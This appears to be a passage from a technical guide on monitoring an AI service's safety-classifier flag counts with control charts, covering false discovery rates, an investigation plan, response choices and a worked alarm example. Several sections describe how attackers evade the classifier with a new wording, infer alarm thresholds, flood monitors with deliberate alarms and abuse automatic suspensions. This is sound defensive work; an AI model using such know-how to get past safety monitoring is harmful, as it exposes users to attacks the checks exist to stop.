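The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that the worst-case rate is 100% for any set of charts with a finite average run length, however long. This happens when nothing ever changes and the defender waits for the first alarm, because every change reported at that moment is false.

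Their remedy lets the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Each chart keeps an e-detector, the kind of running score behind the mixture monitor. With K charts, a monitoring period of H days and a permitted false discovery rate of q, the defender does the following each day:

1. Sort the K scores from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest number r for which the r-th score is at least KH/(qr).
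3. Report the r charts with the highest scores.

With 200 charts, 90 days and a rate of 10%, a chart that rises alone must reach a score of 180,000. If five charts rise together, each must reach only 36,000. A single mixture monitor with an average run length of at least 370 days must reach a score of 370.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 charts over 400 observations. When nothing changed, using the charts separately raised a false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for a rule that corrected for the number of charts. The corrected rule was slower to detect real shifts, however. When ten charts shifted by half a standard deviation, it took 85 observations on average to identify eight of them, compared with 61 for the separate charts.

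A false discovery rate of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are real, because the average includes periods with no alarm. If a campaign came once in ten years and each quarter had a 10% chance of a false alarm, about four alarms in five would be false even if the charts caught every campaign. Some older methods for controlling the rate also lose sensitivity when events are rare. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) presents rules designed to stay sensitive when anomalies are very rare and neighbouring observations are correlated, as daily flag counts often are.

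Sometimes the team only needs to know that something has changed somewhere. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a simple method that adds the CUSUMs of all the charts and raises one alarm when the total passes a threshold. This can detect a change sooner when many groups change, but someone then has to find out which ones.

### The order of investigation

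The direction of a change is weak evidence of its cause. Rosen (2022), in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022*, explains several changes in the amount of content Facebook acted on. Spam almost doubled, from 734 million pieces to 1.4 billion, because of attacks in August. Terrorism-related content also rose, from 13.5 million to 16.7 million, but because harmless videos had got into the bank of known material used for matching. Hate speech fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million because the detection technology had become more accurate.

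Quality engineers write down in advance what to check after an alarm, in an out-of-control action plan. A plan for a flag chart should begin by saving the day's traffic, verdicts and limits, since attackers may abandon their accounts. The checks then go from cheap to expensive:

1. **The count and the system.** Did every request get a verdict? Did anyone change the classifier, its threshold, the policy or the counting code? Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) lists many such cases, including a rise in fake-account removals in 2023 that came entirely from a new accounting method.
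2. **Seeded test prompts.** A drop in the test result, overall or for one topic, points to a fault in the classifier.
3. **The mix of traffic.** Multiply each group's requests today by its baseline flag rate and add up the results. If the sum is close to today's count, a change in the mix explains the alarm.
4. **Accounts.** Find out whether the change comes from a few accounts, new accounts or accounts that share payment details.
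5. **A labelled audit.** Label flagged and passed requests from the groups that stand out, plus a random sample from everywhere else.

The first two checks can take minutes and the audit can take days. Hospitals do something like the third check when they ask whether a change in death rates reflects sicker patients. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* found that adjusting for patients' risk made little difference to which changes over time stood out in New York's heart-bypass data. A defender can't assume that adjustment will matter so little, because harmless requests produce nearly all the flags.

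The next table shows the usual pattern for each cause.

| Cause | Flag count | System | Test prompts | Where the change is | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Falls | Requests without verdicts | Misses on the affected route | All traffic or one product | Ordinary attacks among passed requests |
| Threshold set too strictly | Rises | Change at a release | Same or better | Every group | Extra flags are false |
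| Release that loses detection | Falls slightly | Change at a release | Worse | Every group or one topic | Known kinds of attack among passed requests |
| New harmless users | Rises | Normal | Normal | One customer, topic or language | Extra flags are false |
| Probing or mass attack | Rises | Normal | Normal | New or linked accounts | Extra flags are true |
| New evasion method | Falls or stays level | Normal | Normal | Accounts still active but no longer flagged | New kinds of attack among passed requests |
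| Attackers leave | Falls slightly | Normal | Normal | Flagged accounts go quiet | No extra missed attacks |
| Chance | Returns to normal | Normal | Normal | No pattern | Usual mix |

A cause justifies closing the alarm only if it is large enough to account for the change, since a release and an attack can happen on the same day.

### When flags fall

In late 2020 Facebook's removals of child nudity and sexual exploitation content fell from 12.4 million pieces in one quarter to 5.4 million in the next. BreakingNews.ie reported that the earlier quarter had been unusually high because improved detection had found a lot of old material. That explained only part of the fall. The rest came from a fault in Facebook's matching tools, which began in mid-November and let through violating content that the company later had to go back and remove.

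An unexplained fall should therefore get the same priority and deadline as a rise. The test prompts can quickly confirm or rule out a general failure. If their results are normal, it is most useful to check whether the accounts that used to produce flags have stopped sending requests or are still sending them without being flagged.

### Choosing a response

Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, argue that research on online abuse concentrates on detection and neglects what to do afterwards. At Meta they built a system that predicts how each possible response would affect a particular account, then picks one. In an experiment on Instagram, it reduced automated data collection by 59% compared with a rule that disabled accounts that scored above a threshold. On Facebook, where the existing rules were more sophisticated, the reduction was 4.5%. Neither experiment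 showed a significant increase in the negative effects on users that the team measured.

Classifiers with 90% precision had already flagged these accounts. When a chart alarm has a 1.5% chance of being real, the first response should do little harm if the alarm is false.

| Response | Main cost | How easily reversed | What attackers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer sampling | Labelling work | Completely | Nothing |
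| Tighter threshold | More harmless requests blocked | Within minutes | Some wordings stop working |
| Account limits or identity checks | Honest users inconvenienced | Quickly, though some users may leave | The limit or check |
| Suspending a feature | Every user loses it | Quickly, but lost work and trust remain | The suspension |
| Retraining the classifier | Days of work and a new baseline | By restoring the old version | Some methods stop working |

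Closer sampling is nearly always a good first step. A stricter threshold blocks many more harmless requests if it applies to everyone. Suppose it raises the detection rate from 90% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. In the running example, it would stop three more attacks a day and block about 1,000 more harmless requests. If the defender applied it only to new accounts that together send 20,000 requests a day, it would block about 20 more harmless requests.

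Suspending a feature makes sense when the audit confirms severe harm and the team can't isolate the accounts responsible. Retraining should come last, as in Sandoval and Topcu's system, because it changes the classifier's internal representation, not just how the probes read it.

Waiting for certainty can also let an attack do more harm. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, would rather act today with a false-positive rate of 2%, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, than halve that rate by tomorrow, when the attack has reached 100,000. They were thinking of phishing, which spreads from account to account. The argument is weaker for an attack that isn't growing, but it still holds if a single success could do great damage.

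### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose the service in the running example has 3% variation between days, so the upper limit is 5,595 flags. On Tuesday the count is 5,710, which is 620 flags, or 3.7 standard deviations, above the centre line.

On Wednesday morning the team finds that every request got a verdict and that nobody has released anything for nine days. The classifier caught 452 of Tuesday's 500 test prompts, which is normal. The topic chart shows 640 malware flags instead of the usual 200.

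Of the 440 extra malware flags, 260 come from a security company that became a customer on Monday. Subtracting those 260 brings the total across all categories to 5,450, which is inside the limits. The alarm should still stay open, because that total is 360 flags, or 2.1 standard deviations, above the expected count, and the account-age chart has also raised an alarm. The second alarm traces to 38 accounts, all opened in the past week with the same payment card. The classifier flagged 150 of their 600 requests, when about three would be normal.

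The team labels all 600 requests, plus 100 of the security company's flags, all of which were false. The 38 accounts sent 230 attacks, and the classifier caught 140 of them, or 61%. Of the 90 that passed, 70 arrived in the last three hours of the day and used one new wording, which the classifier never flagged. The attackers had stopped searching for a wording that worked and started using the one they had found, so Wednesday's count would probably have looked normal.

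The team suspends the 38 accounts and searches stored traffic for the new wording. It finds nine more accounts that use it, none of which had been flagged, and reviews and then suspends them. It gives the security company its own chart, adds the wording to the test set and collects separate examples for retraining. The team samples new accounts more heavily until the classifier can recognise the wording. It leaves the general threshold unchanged and excludes Tuesday from future baselines.

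The remaining 210 extra flags are 1.25 standard deviations, which is within normal variation. The team also writes down a prediction that the total should return to about 5,090 once the suspended accounts are gone and the security company is counted separately. If it settles well below that, something else has changed.

### How attackers can exploit the response

An attacker can cause alarms on purpose. In this example, about 505 extra flags would give an even chance of an alarm on any one day. Two alarms a week would add up to about 104 a year, compared with fewer than one for a genuine campaign. Staff might reasonably conclude that the chart is broken and ignore it, or widen the limits, which would let the attacker do more without causing an alarm. The alarms can also keep investigators busy while an attack runs elsewhere.

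The best defence is to treat an alarm with no innocent cause as evidence of hostile activity rather than a false alarm, even if none of the requests succeeded. The team should track the accounts behind repeated alarms and never widen limits just because alarms have become frequent. It can also fully investigate a few dismissed alarms chosen at random, so that an attacker can't rely on the team ignoring a familiar pattern.

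Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. *Attacks against machine learning* describes attackers who abuse feedback mechanisms to manipulate a detection system. Someone with a stolen access key could send harmful requests in a customer's name until the company suspends that customer. A person therefore needs to check whether the account holder is the culprit or a victim before the company responds severely.

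Visible reactions also reveal where the limits are. If the company always tightens its threshold the day after an alarm, an attacker who raises volume step by step can work out the alarm level. Attackers also learn from responses to individual accounts. When Wilson and colleagues added a warning that suspected scrapers had to acknowledge, automated requests fell by 15%. A month later, some abusive accounts were resuming almost immediately after the warning, and the system had cut its use of the warning from 13% of cases to 4%.

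Stein and colleagues recommend hiding the defender's response from the attacker where possible. Facebook let a suspected phisher see their own messages while concealing them from the intended victims. An AI company can't easily copy this, because the attacker is the person who receives the answer. The company can vary the timing of suspensions and batch them, but delay lets attacks through. At 90 successful attacks a day, a random delay of up to three days would let through about 135 more on average, so delay is unsuitable for the most dangerous topics.

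### What to record when there is no alarm

A day without an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a campaign is under way, and the chart has a 20% chance of detecting a campaign on a given day. After a day without an alarm, the chance of a campaign is still about 8%. If all the campaign's requests get past the classifier, the lack of an alarm provides no evidence of safety.

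*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent failures. Someone eventually noticed these failures and made them public, so the figure doesn't measure how many remain undiscovered.

A useful daily record makes it possible to judge later what the silence was worth. It should include:

- the number of requests, verdicts and flags at each stage, with the classifier version and threshold;
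- the baseline and limits in force, and the current value of each CUSUM;
- the test-prompt results by topic, and the date of the newest prompts;
- the number of audit labels, how the defender chose the sample, and any missed attacks;
- the smallest change each chart would probably have detected;
- any chart, test or audit that didn't run.

Pal and colleagues protect users' privacy by keeping raw prompts and responses out of Uber's routine metrics. A defender who does the same needs a separate, restricted store of sampled traffic to search when a new attack method is discovered. In the daily entry, the defender can then record more than "no alarm", for example that 10,000 labels contained no missed attacks and that the charts would probably have missed 200 extra attempts.
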